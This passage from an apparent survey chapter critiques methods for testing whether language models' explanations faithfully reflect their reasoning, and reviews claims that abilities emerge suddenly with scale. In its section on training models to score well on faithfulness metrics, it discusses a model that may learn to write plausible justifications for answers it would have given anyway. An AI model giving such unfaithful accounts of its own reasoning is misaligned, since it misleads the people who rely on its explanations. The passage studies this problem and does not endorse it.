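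The published scores also don't match the description. Shailya and colleagues write that they average the three components, which for Llama 3 on one dataset are 0.214, 0.405 and 0.764. Their average is 0.461, but the published faithfulness score is 0.5845, the average of the last two. The same is true of 11 of the 12 published scores. Most of the scores thus seem to leave out the question-answering component, which means they avoid its circularity but don't follow the paper's definition of the metric.

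### How a later study used the score

In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (August 2026), Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues used the faithfulness half of LExT to choose examples for prompts. Before each new question, they gave the model six solved problems with explanations, all of which it had previously got wrong, and measured whether accuracy improved. Unlike Shailya and colleagues, they had the model under test also write the questions and the opposite explanation, so the same model produced and assessed nearly everything. They averaged the three parts of the faithfulness measure and labelled the top quarter of explanations in each dataset as faithful.

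With randomly chosen self-explanations, accuracy averaged 70.6% across four models and six datasets. Choosing the ones with the highest LExT faithfulness scores instead raised accuracy by 1.0 percentage point, and choosing the lowest-scoring ones lowered it by 3.5 points. The effects varied widely. On school maths problems, the highest-scoring explanations raised one model's accuracy by 35 points and lowered another's by almost 6.

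These gains are not evidence that the selected explanations were faithful. The model had got the example problems wrong, so Dhaini and colleagues told it the right answers and had it write new explanations for them. A clear explanation of the right method could help with the next problem without describing how the model reached its own wrong answer.

Dhaini and colleagues also tried a second metric, based only on whether a rewritten explanation changes the answer. The two metrics gave conflicting labels to about half of the explanations. Some of this disagreement could come from the fixed cut-off. If one metric labels 25% of explanations faithful and an unrelated one labels 50% faithful, they will conflict in half of cases. Dhaini and colleagues advise against treating either metric as the truth.

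### Questions that a judge can answer

Grader models still have advantages. They can mark thousands of explanations with the same instructions, which would be slow and expensive with people, and other evaluators can repeat the procedure. They can also assess content that simpler measures miss. One medical explanation in Shailya and colleagues' tests was just a chatbot introducing itself as an assistant for healthcare professionals. It scored 0.75 for accuracy because it contained medical vocabulary. But when a language model wrote the question that this text would answer, that question had a similarity of only 0.39 to the real one, which showed that the text was irrelevant.

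A language model is therefore a reasonable grader when the answer is in the texts it receives. It can check whether an explanation mentions the allergy, contradicts the prompt or addresses the user's question, provided that evaluators compare a sample of its verdicts with people's. For specialist content, those people need relevant expertise. Ratings from the intended readers are enough to establish whether they find an explanation clear. To find out whether it improves their decisions, researchers have to observe those decisions, including cases where the AI is wrong.

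Judging faithfulness requires evidence about the model's behaviour, but a grader can help interpret that evidence. An evaluator could remove Maria's allergy from the prompt over many runs and find that the recommendation usually changes from azithromycin to amoxicillin. The grader would then only have to decide whether the explanation gives the allergy as a reason for choosing azithromycin, and could accept a paraphrase such as "penicillins are unsafe for her". An explanation that added an invented pregnancy as a second reason would also pass this check, so the evaluator would have to test each stated reason separately.

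## Checking the tests against explanations known to be true or false

Evaluators use faithfulness metrics because they don't have the true explanation to compare against. When two metrics disagree, evaluators can't look up which is right, so they need separate evidence that a metric works. That evidence may need checking too, and so may whatever is used to check it.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example of two metrics disagreeing. It compares four attributions for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's attribution ranked last on sufficiency but first on a metric based on how many words must be deleted before the label flips.

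### Diagnosticity

To compare metrics, Chan and colleagues defined diagnosticity, which is how often a metric scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that explanation $u$ is more faithful than explanation $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that metric $F$ gives $u$ the better score. If a metric gives the faithful explanation the better score in 70 of 100 pairs, its diagnosticity is 0.7. Choosing at random would give about 0.5. A diagnosticity far below 0.5 can mean that the metric tends to give the unfaithful explanation the better score.

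The formula requires pairs of explanations for which the more faithful one is already known. Chan and colleagues call this a paradox and instead use pairs that are very likely to be in the right order. They pair an attribution from an established method, such as LIME, with random scores for the same words. They also prove that if each pair is in the right order with probability greater than $1 - \varepsilon$, the estimate is off by less than $\varepsilon$. They assume that $\varepsilon$ is small but do not measure it.

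Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best of the six metrics tested on text classifiers. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), which introduced the soft deletion measures, reports much worse results for normalised versions of the same two metrics. Normalised comprehensiveness averaged 0.394 and normalised sufficiency 0.349, compared with 0.529 and 0.462 for the soft versions. Even on classifiers, only soft comprehensiveness averaged above chance.

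Random scores can serve as a false attribution, but the same approach doesn't work for explanations in prose, because random words could score low on a metric merely for being gibberish.

### Editing a model to give it a known reason

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, produce readable false explanations by changing what a model knows. Their method, causal diagnosticity, works as follows:

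1. Choose a question, such as "Is Paris the capital of France?"
2. Edit one copy of a model so that Berlin is the capital of France, and another copy so that London is. Both now answer "No", but for different reasons.
3. Write an explanation of the "No" for each copy, with Berlin as the French capital in one and London in the other.
4. Use the metric to score both explanations on the Berlin model.
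5. Count a success if the Berlin explanation gets the higher score.

The diagnosticity is the share of successes over all questions:

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|} \sum_{(\bar{\varepsilon},\, \tilde{\varepsilon}) \in Z} \mathbb{1}\left(F_{\bar{M}}(\bar{\varepsilon}) > F_{\bar{M}}(\tilde{\varepsilon})\right)$$

$Z$ is the set of pairs, $\bar{M}$ the Berlin model, $\bar{\varepsilon}$ the Berlin explanation and $\tilde{\varepsilon}$ the London one. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

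For the main results, the researchers edited the models simply by putting the new fact in the prompt, with an instruction to use it. They also wrote the explanations in advance instead of having the models generate them. There were four tasks:

- Fact-checking: questions like the one about Paris.
- Analogy: complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___". One model can use the fact that both cities are capitals, while the other can use only the fact that each is a city in its country.
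- Object counting: say how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is still two if an edit makes the countertop a fruit and the grape a piece of furniture.
- Multi-hop reasoning: answer questions that need several facts, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. One edit gives Genghis Khan seven children and the other gives him eleven, both more than Caesar's three.

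The table shows the diagnosticity of seven metrics for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, in that order. CC-SHAP appears twice because it applies both to explanations written after the answer and to chains of thought.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
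| Inserted words | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Truncated reasoning | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Added mistake | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrased reasoning | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

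No metric was significantly better than chance on every task with both models. Paraphrasing came closest. It was significantly better than chance in five of eight measurements, but its scores were mostly below 0.6. No metric was significantly better than chance on multi-hop questions. But that task had only 200 questions, so a score had to reach roughly 0.56 to be significant, compared with about 0.53 for a task with 1,000 questions.

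### Ties and reversed preferences

The formula counts a success only if the faithful explanation scores strictly higher, so a tie counts as a failure. The metrics with scores near zero therefore don't necessarily rate the unfaithful explanation higher in most pairs. Suppose a yes-or-no metric gives both explanations the same result in 96 of 100 pairs, rates the faithful one higher in three, and rates the unfaithful one higher in one. Its diagnosticity is 0.03, although it was right in three of the four pairs without a tie. If each tie counted as half a success, its score would be 0.51.

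The design of two of the metrics makes ties almost inevitable. An explanation written in advance is very unlikely to mention a word that the evaluator later inserts at random, so the inserted-word test gives both explanations the same verdict. Simulatability depends on whether an observer can predict the answer, and both explanations support the answer "No". Counterfactual simulation might do better, since an observer who reads the Berlin explanation would expect the model to say "Yes" to "Is Berlin the capital of France?"

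Zaman and Srivastava also compared yes-or-no and continuous versions of the four metrics that alter the chain of thought. The yes-or-no version checks whether the answer changes, and the continuous version measures how much its probability changes. The continuous version had the higher diagnosticity in all 16 comparisons. For the filler metric on fact-checking, it scored 0.824, compared with 0.008 for the yes-or-no version. Continuous scores are more useful because they can separate explanations that leave the answer unchanged, but the advantage is this large mostly because of the rule about ties.

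Ties are unlikely to explain the low scores of continuous metrics. Filler scored 0.28 with Gemma on fact-checking, which suggests that it usually preferred the unfaithful explanation. One possible reason is that the metric counts any change in the answer's probability, whether up or down. Suppose the Berlin model gives "No" these probabilities:

| Explanation | With the explanation | With dots instead | Change |
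|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| London | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

The London explanation contradicts the fact in the prompt and makes the model less certain. Replacing it with dots restores the model's confidence, and the filler metric counts this large change as a sign of faithfulness. The paraphrasing metric gives higher scores to small changes, so it would tend to favor the other explanation. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen's scores on object counting fit this account: 0.936 for paraphrasing and 0.084 for filler. If this account is right, paraphrasing succeeds on that task because unfaithful explanations make the model less certain, not because the metric detects which reason the model used.

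The metrics were not more reliable overall on larger models. From the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen to the 72-billion-parameter version, the paraphrasing metric improved from 0.741 to 0.936 on object counting but fell from 0.711 to 0.396 on analogies.

### Whether the edit changes the reasoning

Causal diagnosticity works only if the edited model uses the new fact. Zaman and Srivastava checked this with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. A model edited to treat Berlin as France's capital should find the Berlin explanation less surprising than the London one. This held for nearly all fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogy pairs. CC-SHAP's 0.94 for Gemma, the highest score in the table, comes from the analogy task, so it is hard to interpret.

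A good result on this check only weakly supports the edits. When the prompt states that Berlin is the capital of France, a model will assign a high probability to a sentence that repeats the statement, even if the statement plays no part in its answer. On fact-checking questions, the answer itself is better evidence, because without the edit the model would normally say that Paris is the capital. On the other three tasks, the correct answer is the same with or without the edit. A model could answer correctly from what it learned in training, without using the new number of Genghis Khan's children, and the supposedly faithful explanation would then be false.

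The researchers repeated the experiment with MEMIT, a method that changes facts in a model's parameters instead of in the prompt. They reported strong correlations between the two sets of diagnosticity scores, such as 0.91 for fact-checking. They found similar correlations when Qwen wrote its own explanations, and concluded that prewritten explanations are a good alternative to these.

These correlations are misleading because simulatability and the inserted-word test score near zero in every version. Two points near zero and six around 0.5 produce a high correlation even if the six are in no consistent order. Without those two metrics, the published scores for fact-checking have a correlation of about −0.4 in both comparisons. Filler's score for Qwen falls from 0.82 to 0.46 when the researchers edit the model with MEMIT, and to 0.48 when the model writes its own explanations. Its one impressive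 result therefore depends on the editing method and on who wrote the explanations.

The metrics score poorly in every version of the experiment, which supports the general finding that they are unreliable. Their ranking does not hold up, so the table is a poor guide to which one to use.

Other studies use different reference points. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) checks whether metrics give a more faithful model a better score than a less faithful one, and finds that some give the less faithful model the better score. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) compares editing the written reasoning with changing the model's activations. In a simple lookup task, the researchers replaced the activations for a stated step with activations from a run with a different fact, then checked whether the answer changed to match that fact. It did for about three-quarters of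 the steps.

Editing the text gave a higher estimate of faithfulness than changing the model's activations in every condition, particularly on the easiest questions. The paper recommends treating text-based scores as upper bounds, but its evidence comes from small models of one family and may not support such a general rule. Edited text is also part of the model's input, while a change to its activations is not, so the two interventions may produce different results for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

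### Training a model to score well on a metric

If two metrics measure the same property, training a model to improve on one should also improve its score on the other. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a framework called FaithMATE. For each question, they generated 40 chains of thought and scored them with one metric. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it over the lowest-scoring one, and measured how its scores changed on all the metrics.

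They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, a set of science questions (OpenBookQA) and a set of logic questions (LogiQA). Five of the six metrics are context-based: truncation, filler, added mistakes, paraphrasing and CC-SHAP. The sixth depends on the model's parameters. For each reasoning step, the researchers train a copy of the model to unlearn the step's content, then see whether the answer changes:

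$$\text{parametric faithfulness} = \frac{\text{steps whose unlearning changes the answer}}{\text{all steps}}$$

If unlearning two of four steps changes the answer, the score is 0.5. Computing this score takes about 20 minutes per question on a high-end chip, compared with 0.04 seconds for truncation. The method also doesn't work well for maths or code, because unlearning a number or a plus sign may disrupt many unrelated calculations.

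| Trained on | Measured on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| A context-based metric | The parametric metric | 40 of 48 |
| The parametric metric | A context-based metric | 47 of 55 |
| A metric that alters the reasoning | Another such metric | 96 of 144 |

The context-based and parametric metrics usually rose together. Sun and colleagues conclude that training on the parametric metric gives more consistent gains than training on a context-based one, but the difference is small. Parametric training produced gains in 85% of cases, and context-based training in 83%. The 85% also leaves out a training run in which Llama did badly on the logic questions, while the 83% includes it. Adding that run back lowers the parametric figure to 48 of 60, or 80%. The researchers also note that gains from context-based training varied greatly in size. On science questions, training on the filler metric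 produced 83% of the gain in parametric faithfulness that direct training did, but training on the added-mistakes metric produced only about 21%. Parametric training was also uneven, and lowered the average paraphrasing score on the same questions.

The metrics that alter the reasoning agreed least with one another. Training on added mistakes lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the paraphrasing score is higher when the answer stays the same, while the other three scores are higher when it changes.

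Two metrics can rise together without measuring faithfulness, or even the same thing. Training also raised accuracy on the science questions in every case, so a general improvement in the model's reasoning could have raised several scores at once. Training a model on randomly selected chains of thought would help separate these effects, but the study has no such comparison.

One of the examples shows how a score can rise. The question was which brake pads would stop a car fastest. Before training, Qwen's reasoning favoured dry pads, but its answer was wet ones. After training, it still answered "wet" but now gave the reason that water "acts as a bonding agent" and increases friction. The truncation score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The new reasoning gets the physics wrong, but that alone doesn't make it unfaithful. It also fits the answer better, but the model may have learned to write a better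 justification for an answer it would have given anyway.

The metrics also usually ranked different chains of thought highest. Only 15% to 25% of the chains top-ranked by a context-based metric were also top-ranked by the parametric metric, though this is well above the 2.5% expected from two random choices among 40. Sun's thesis, which includes the study as its sixth chapter, presents it as a way to examine the reliability of faithfulness metrics. In the paper itself, Sun and colleagues describe a narrower scope, saying that they measure agreement between the metrics and do not verify their validity.

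### Controls with nothing to find

Evaluators can also test a method where there is no correct explanation to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the data in the usual way. They found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because they had made many comparisons without correcting for those that would look significant by chance.

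*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which interpretability methods appeared to explain neural networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Attribution maps for images can still look sensible after researchers randomise a network's parameters. Methods that search for the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour have also found explanations in random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues recommend that evaluators routinely compare against random networks when they score descriptions of features.

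*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. The evaluator applies the same method to the trained network and to $B$ random versions of it, then computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

If three of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get $p$ below 0.05 if none of them matches or beats the trained one.

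The paper applies the test to probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT told positive from negative film reviews better than guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 random versions of BERT. A random network still passes on some information about which words a review contains, and a word like "superb" is a good clue by itself. The probes' success therefore doesn't show that training gave BERT a representation of sentiment.

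For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did significantly better than random networks. The paper points out that the other layers may still contain this information, but much of it comes directly from the words. In a third experiment, probes predicted the location of places from the activations of the model Pythia 160M. The final layers did better than random ones, so the test does not reject everything.

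Instead of randomising all the parameters, evaluators can randomise a single part of the network, use a partly trained version or shuffle the labels. Each control tests something different, so a result is informative only if the evaluator reports which one they used.

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, shuffled the data instead of randomising the model. They trained a simple program to predict properties of things, such as what an animal looks like or eats, from a language model's word embeddings. Researchers often take success at this task as evidence that the embeddings contain knowledge of those properties. The scores below are for 541 concepts and measure how well the program's ten highest-ranked properties match the real ones, where 1 is perfect. The ceiling is the program's score when its input is the properties themselves.

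| Properties | Score | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Shuffled among the concepts | 0.10 | 0.13 |

A score of 0.25 is close to the most this method can achieve, even though it looks low. The shuffled properties score 0.10 despite having no meaningful connection to the concepts, so part of the original score comes from the structure of the data.

Abdelhalim and colleagues go further and write that the shuffled properties scored nearly as high as the real ones. But the shuffled properties scored 0.10 and the real ones 0.25. The shuffled score is close only to its own ceiling, which is lower. They also replaced the concepts' categories with random ones, which lowered the score only from 0.25 to 0.23. This small drop is not surprising, because they left all the other properties intact. The experiment is a good reason to report baselines and ceilings, but it doesn't show that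 the embeddings contain no knowledge of the properties.

When the researchers shuffled a model's word embeddings or added noise, maps of its attention weights still appeared to show grammatical relations. This is a reason to be cautious about judging such maps by eye, but they did not report how much of the apparent structure remained.

A random network is a poor control for free-text explanations because it writes gibberish that any judge would reject. A better control is a fluent explanation taken from elsewhere, such as the explanations from other models that Mayne and colleagues substituted for the originals.

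### When several explanations fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats beating a random network as a low bar. It proposes that researchers treat every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of error. In this view, an explanation is a simplified model of the network that predicts the answers to certain questions about it, such as what the output would be if a particular activation changed. Its error is

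$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\left(q(\text{network}),\; S_e(q)\right)\right]$$

where $q$ is a question drawn from a chosen set $\mu$, $q(\text{network})$ is the true answer, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ predicts, and $D$ measures the difference between them. $L(e)$ is the average difference over all the questions.

A low error doesn't show that an explanation is correct if a different explanation has an equally low error. The paper gives the example of a tiny network that receives a 0 or a 1 and copies it to two internal units, A and B. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. The explanation "the network works through A" predicts every output correctly, and so does "the network works through B". More data of the same kind won't distinguish between them, and neither will a preference for the simpler explanation, because the two are equally simple.

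Another intervention can show which explanation is correct. If the evaluator gives the network a 0 but forces A to 1, the output is 1, which the explanation based only on B fails to predict. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the explanation based only on A, leaving only the explanation that includes both units.

The same problem can arise with Maria's prescription. Suppose the prompt mentions her penicillin allergy and also includes a doctor's note that rules out amoxicillin. If either is enough for the model to recommend azithromycin, deleting only one changes nothing, and testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Deleting both would reveal their combined effect in one more run, but a long prompt has too many combinations to test them all. In a large network, it is also hard to know in advance which interventions will distinguish the competing explanations. When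 several explanations fit the evidence, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one.

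## Emergent capabilities and how scoring can create them

Developers train language models to predict text, yet large models can also add numbers, answer exam questions and explain their own answers. Researchers call such an ability emergent if smaller models lack it. In the early 2020s, many of these abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Some of that suddenness came from how researchers scored the answers, and scoring can also make improvements in models' explanations look sudden.

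### What the definition includes

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Their discussion adds two further properties, so a claim of emergence usually has four parts:

- Absence: small models do no better than random guessing, which means about 25% on questions with four options and close to 0% on sums.
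- Presence: large models do much better than that.
- Abruptness: performance stays flat until models reach a certain scale, then rises steeply.
- Unpredictability: nobody could have foreseen the rise by extending the trend from smaller models.

Scale here means the number of parameters or the amount of computation used in training. An ability can be absent in small models and present in large ones without its appearance being abrupt or hard to predict. For example, accuracy might rise from 0% to 60% in steps of 20 percentage points, one for each tenfold increase in scale.

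On a set of simple arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. A better example of unpredictability is Word in Context, a test in which the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but 540 billion parameters, then did better than chance.

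However, an ability does not always appear at the same model size. On 14 tasks where GPT-3 and a LaMDA model with 137 billion parameters were near chance, a PaLM model with only 62 billion did better, perhaps because of its training data.

In the 1972 essay "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson argued that a complex system can have properties that nobody could predict, even from precise knowledge of its parts. Wei and colleagues trace their definition of emergence to this essay, and *Emergence* (2025), which follows the concept from physics to computer science, presents the two together. But Anderson compares a whole with its parts, while Wei and colleagues compare large models with small ones. If even the smallest model translates a little and translation improves steadily with size, then translation is not emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense. It may still be emergent in Anderson's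 sense, because no single parameter translates anything, and someone who read all the parameters might still not see how the model translates.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo challenged the claims of abruptness and unpredictability in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They start from the finding that a model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a lower loss means a higher probability for the correct token. If the loss follows a power law in the number of parameters $N$, that probability is

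$$p(N) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ a negative one. Suppose that an answer has $L$ tokens and counts as correct only if every token matches. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^L \qquad\qquad \text{average number of wrong tokens} \approx L(1 - p)$$

For an answer of 10 tokens, the two scores are as follows.

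| Accuracy per token | Exact match | Wrong tokens on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

When accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.95, an improvement of less than a fifth, the exact-match score rises more than fivefold. This jump doesn't require any special change inside the model.

Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model with an exact-match rate of 0.001 will get every answer wrong on about 90% of 100-question tests, so it will usually appear to have no ability at all. Gaps between model sizes have a similar effect. Of the four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could use, the second largest had 6.7 billion parameters and the largest had 175 billion, so a gradual rise between those sizes would look like a jump.

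The assumption of independent errors is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a model answers four out of five questions perfectly and gets every token of the fifth wrong, 80% of its tokens are right and its exact-match score is 0.80, not the 0.11 expected if errors were independent. How much exact-match scoring distorts the curve therefore depends on whether errors are scattered across many answers or concentrated in a few.

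"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that an ability can seem to appear suddenly because of how answers are scored. The paper tests this on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems answered by GPT-3 models of different sizes. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size, but counting the changes needed to correct each of the same answers showed steady improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

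Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Jason Wei had identified there appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match or a pass-or-fail multiple-choice grade. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use these two rules. In a more direct test, they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with a continuous measure, and the jumps disappeared. They also created a jump on purpose. They trained small networks to reconstruct images, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only images with an error below a chosen cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They conclude that some reported cases of emergence are products of the analysis, but they don't claim that real emergence is impossible.

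Exact-match scoring marks "forty-two" wrong when the expected answer is "42", so a model can appear to gain an ability when it has only learned the expected format. Counting wrong tokens gives a smoother score but still compares symbols rather than numerical values. If the right answer is 2000 and each digit is a token, "1999" has four wrong tokens and "9000" has one, although 1999 is much closer. A smooth curve under this score therefore doesn't prove that the model's arithmetic ability improved smoothly.

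Pass-or-fail scores are still reasonable for many purposes. An account number with nine correct digits out of ten is useless, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score depends on what people need. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) interprets their argument to mean that if an ability is called emergent because it is unpredictable, that reason disappears once a continuous score makes the ability predictable.

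### Jumps on multiple-choice questions

Wei and colleagues warned in 2022 that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress. On six tasks, they found that loss improved as small models got larger, even while accuracy stayed near chance. But they considered this explanation incomplete because performance also jumped on classification tasks, which don't require the model to get a long answer completely right.

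A different kind of threshold applies there. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a general formula for it:

$$A_s = P(Z_s > \tau)$$

A model of scale $s$ gets a continuous score $Z_s$ on each case and passes if that score reaches the pass mark $\tau$. $A_s$ is the share of cases that pass. Suppose a small model gives the correct option on a question a probability of 0.20 and the strongest wrong option 0.30, while a larger model gives them 0.28 and 0.26. The grade for that question changes from 0 to 1, although the probability of the correct option rose by only 0.08.

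Scoring with a pass mark explains a jump on one question better than a jump on a whole benchmark. If models reach the pass mark on 1,000 questions at many different model sizes, the average grade rises gradually. The average rises sharply only if models reach the pass mark on many questions at about the same size, and the scoring rule alone doesn't explain why that would happen.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares models by their loss on training text instead of their size. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of 12 datasets, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and maths problems, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about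 2.2, and then began to improve. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. Du and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent if it is absent in models with a higher loss and present in models with a lower one.

For the exam questions, the threshold remained when they measured the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy. They also used the Brier score, the continuous measure that had removed LaMDA's jumps. For a question with $C$ options, it is

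$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_{j=1}^{C} (y_j - \hat{y}_j)^2$$

where $\hat{y}_j$ is the probability that the model gives to option $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. The Brier score also improved faster below a loss of 2.2, but it had already been improving above it. Du and colleagues point out that a better Brier score does not always mean better performance on the task. For example, a model that puts all its probability on a random one of four options has an average score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 0.25 has a score of 0.75, although it knows just as little. The smooth curves for LaMDA might therefore partly reflect less overconfidence instead of growing knowledge.

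The results of Du and colleagues are better evidence that capabilities emerge unpredictably than that they emerge abruptly. Someone who saw only the flat part of the curve could not have predicted the rise, but the rise was gradual.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024), a theoretical reply, describes an artificial retrieval task that a model cannot solve with fewer than a certain number of layers. The task is a convincing example of a real minimum size, but it doesn't show that the abilities reported in large language models have the same cause.

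### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Earlier studies mostly did not examine whether the same training procedure gives the same result twice. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and other random choices. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of models that mostly succeeded and one of models that mostly failed.

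Suppose the chance of a successful training run is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four model sizes, and a successful model gets 80% of answers right while a failed one gets none. The average over many runs rises gradually, from 8% to 24%, 48% and 72%. But researchers usually train only one large model of each size, so they might see 0%, 0%, 80% and 80%. In this example, the jump from 0% to 80% is a real difference between two individual models, but the size at which it appears depends partly on luck.

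The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token of each answer. That measure is continuous, but one bad token can still determine the result, as with exact match, so this is not a very demanding check.

They found similar clusters with the half-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then continued training it on mixtures of news and exam questions, with 80 runs per mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near 0% on the exam benchmark MMLU. At 10%, some runs remained near 0% and others reached 25% or more. Above 20%, all the runs scored around 25% or higher. The questions had four options, so guessing would give 25%, and models that scored near 0% were not answering in the required format. The clusters therefore differed largely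 in the ability to use that format rather than in knowledge of the subjects.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for sudden jumps in ability during the training of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. In one task, the model saw a sequence of digits, then the start of the same sequence again, and had to supply the next digit. The probability of the correct digit stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. The time of the jump varied with the seed, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

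The answer is a single token, so the jump cannot come from multiplying accuracies over a long answer. But slow progress can still be hard to see when probability is plotted. If the loss falls from 9 to 5, the probability of the correct token rises from 0.0001 to 0.007, and both values look like zero on an ordinary graph. If the loss later falls from 2 to 0.5, the probability rises from 0.14 to 0.61.

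Baherwani and colleagues also found evidence inside the models. The jump coincided with a change in which earlier tokens the attention heads drew on (a head is a component with its own attention weights). When the researchers copied the new attention patterns of 16 heads into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. They had chosen those heads for their effect on the same answer, which made a strong result more likely. Still, the internal change would be real even if a smoother score showed gradual improvement.

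The case for scoring artefacts has also continued. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) predicts that abilities which appear suddenly under a pass-or-fail score will look gradual under a continuous one. It proposes a test:

1. Score models of many sizes with both kinds of measure.
2. Fit a curve to the continuous scores of the models below the jump.
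3. Use the curve to predict the size at which models will pass.
4. Compare the prediction with the size at which they do.

An abrupt change in the continuous score itself would be evidence against the theory. The Pythia results don't quite show this, because they compare stages of training instead of model sizes, and the published curves plot probabilities, whereas the theory would suggest using log-probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends further checks, including trying different prompts, reporting easy and hard questions separately, and looking for changes inside the model that come before the visible jump.

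Scoring rules explain the early arithmetic results well, but not why a model learns a task in one training run and fails to in another. It is now hard to assess a claim that an ability emerged without knowing how the task was scored, how many training runs there were, and whether performance jumped as models grew or as one model trained.

### When a model seems to start explaining itself

Wei and colleagues listed two uses of explanations as emergent abilities. Chain of thought improved LaMDA's answers to maths problems only at around 100 billion parameters, and adding explanations to the examples in a prompt helped DeepMind's Gopher only at 280 billion. Both results concern accuracy, so they do not show when models became able to explain themselves faithfully.

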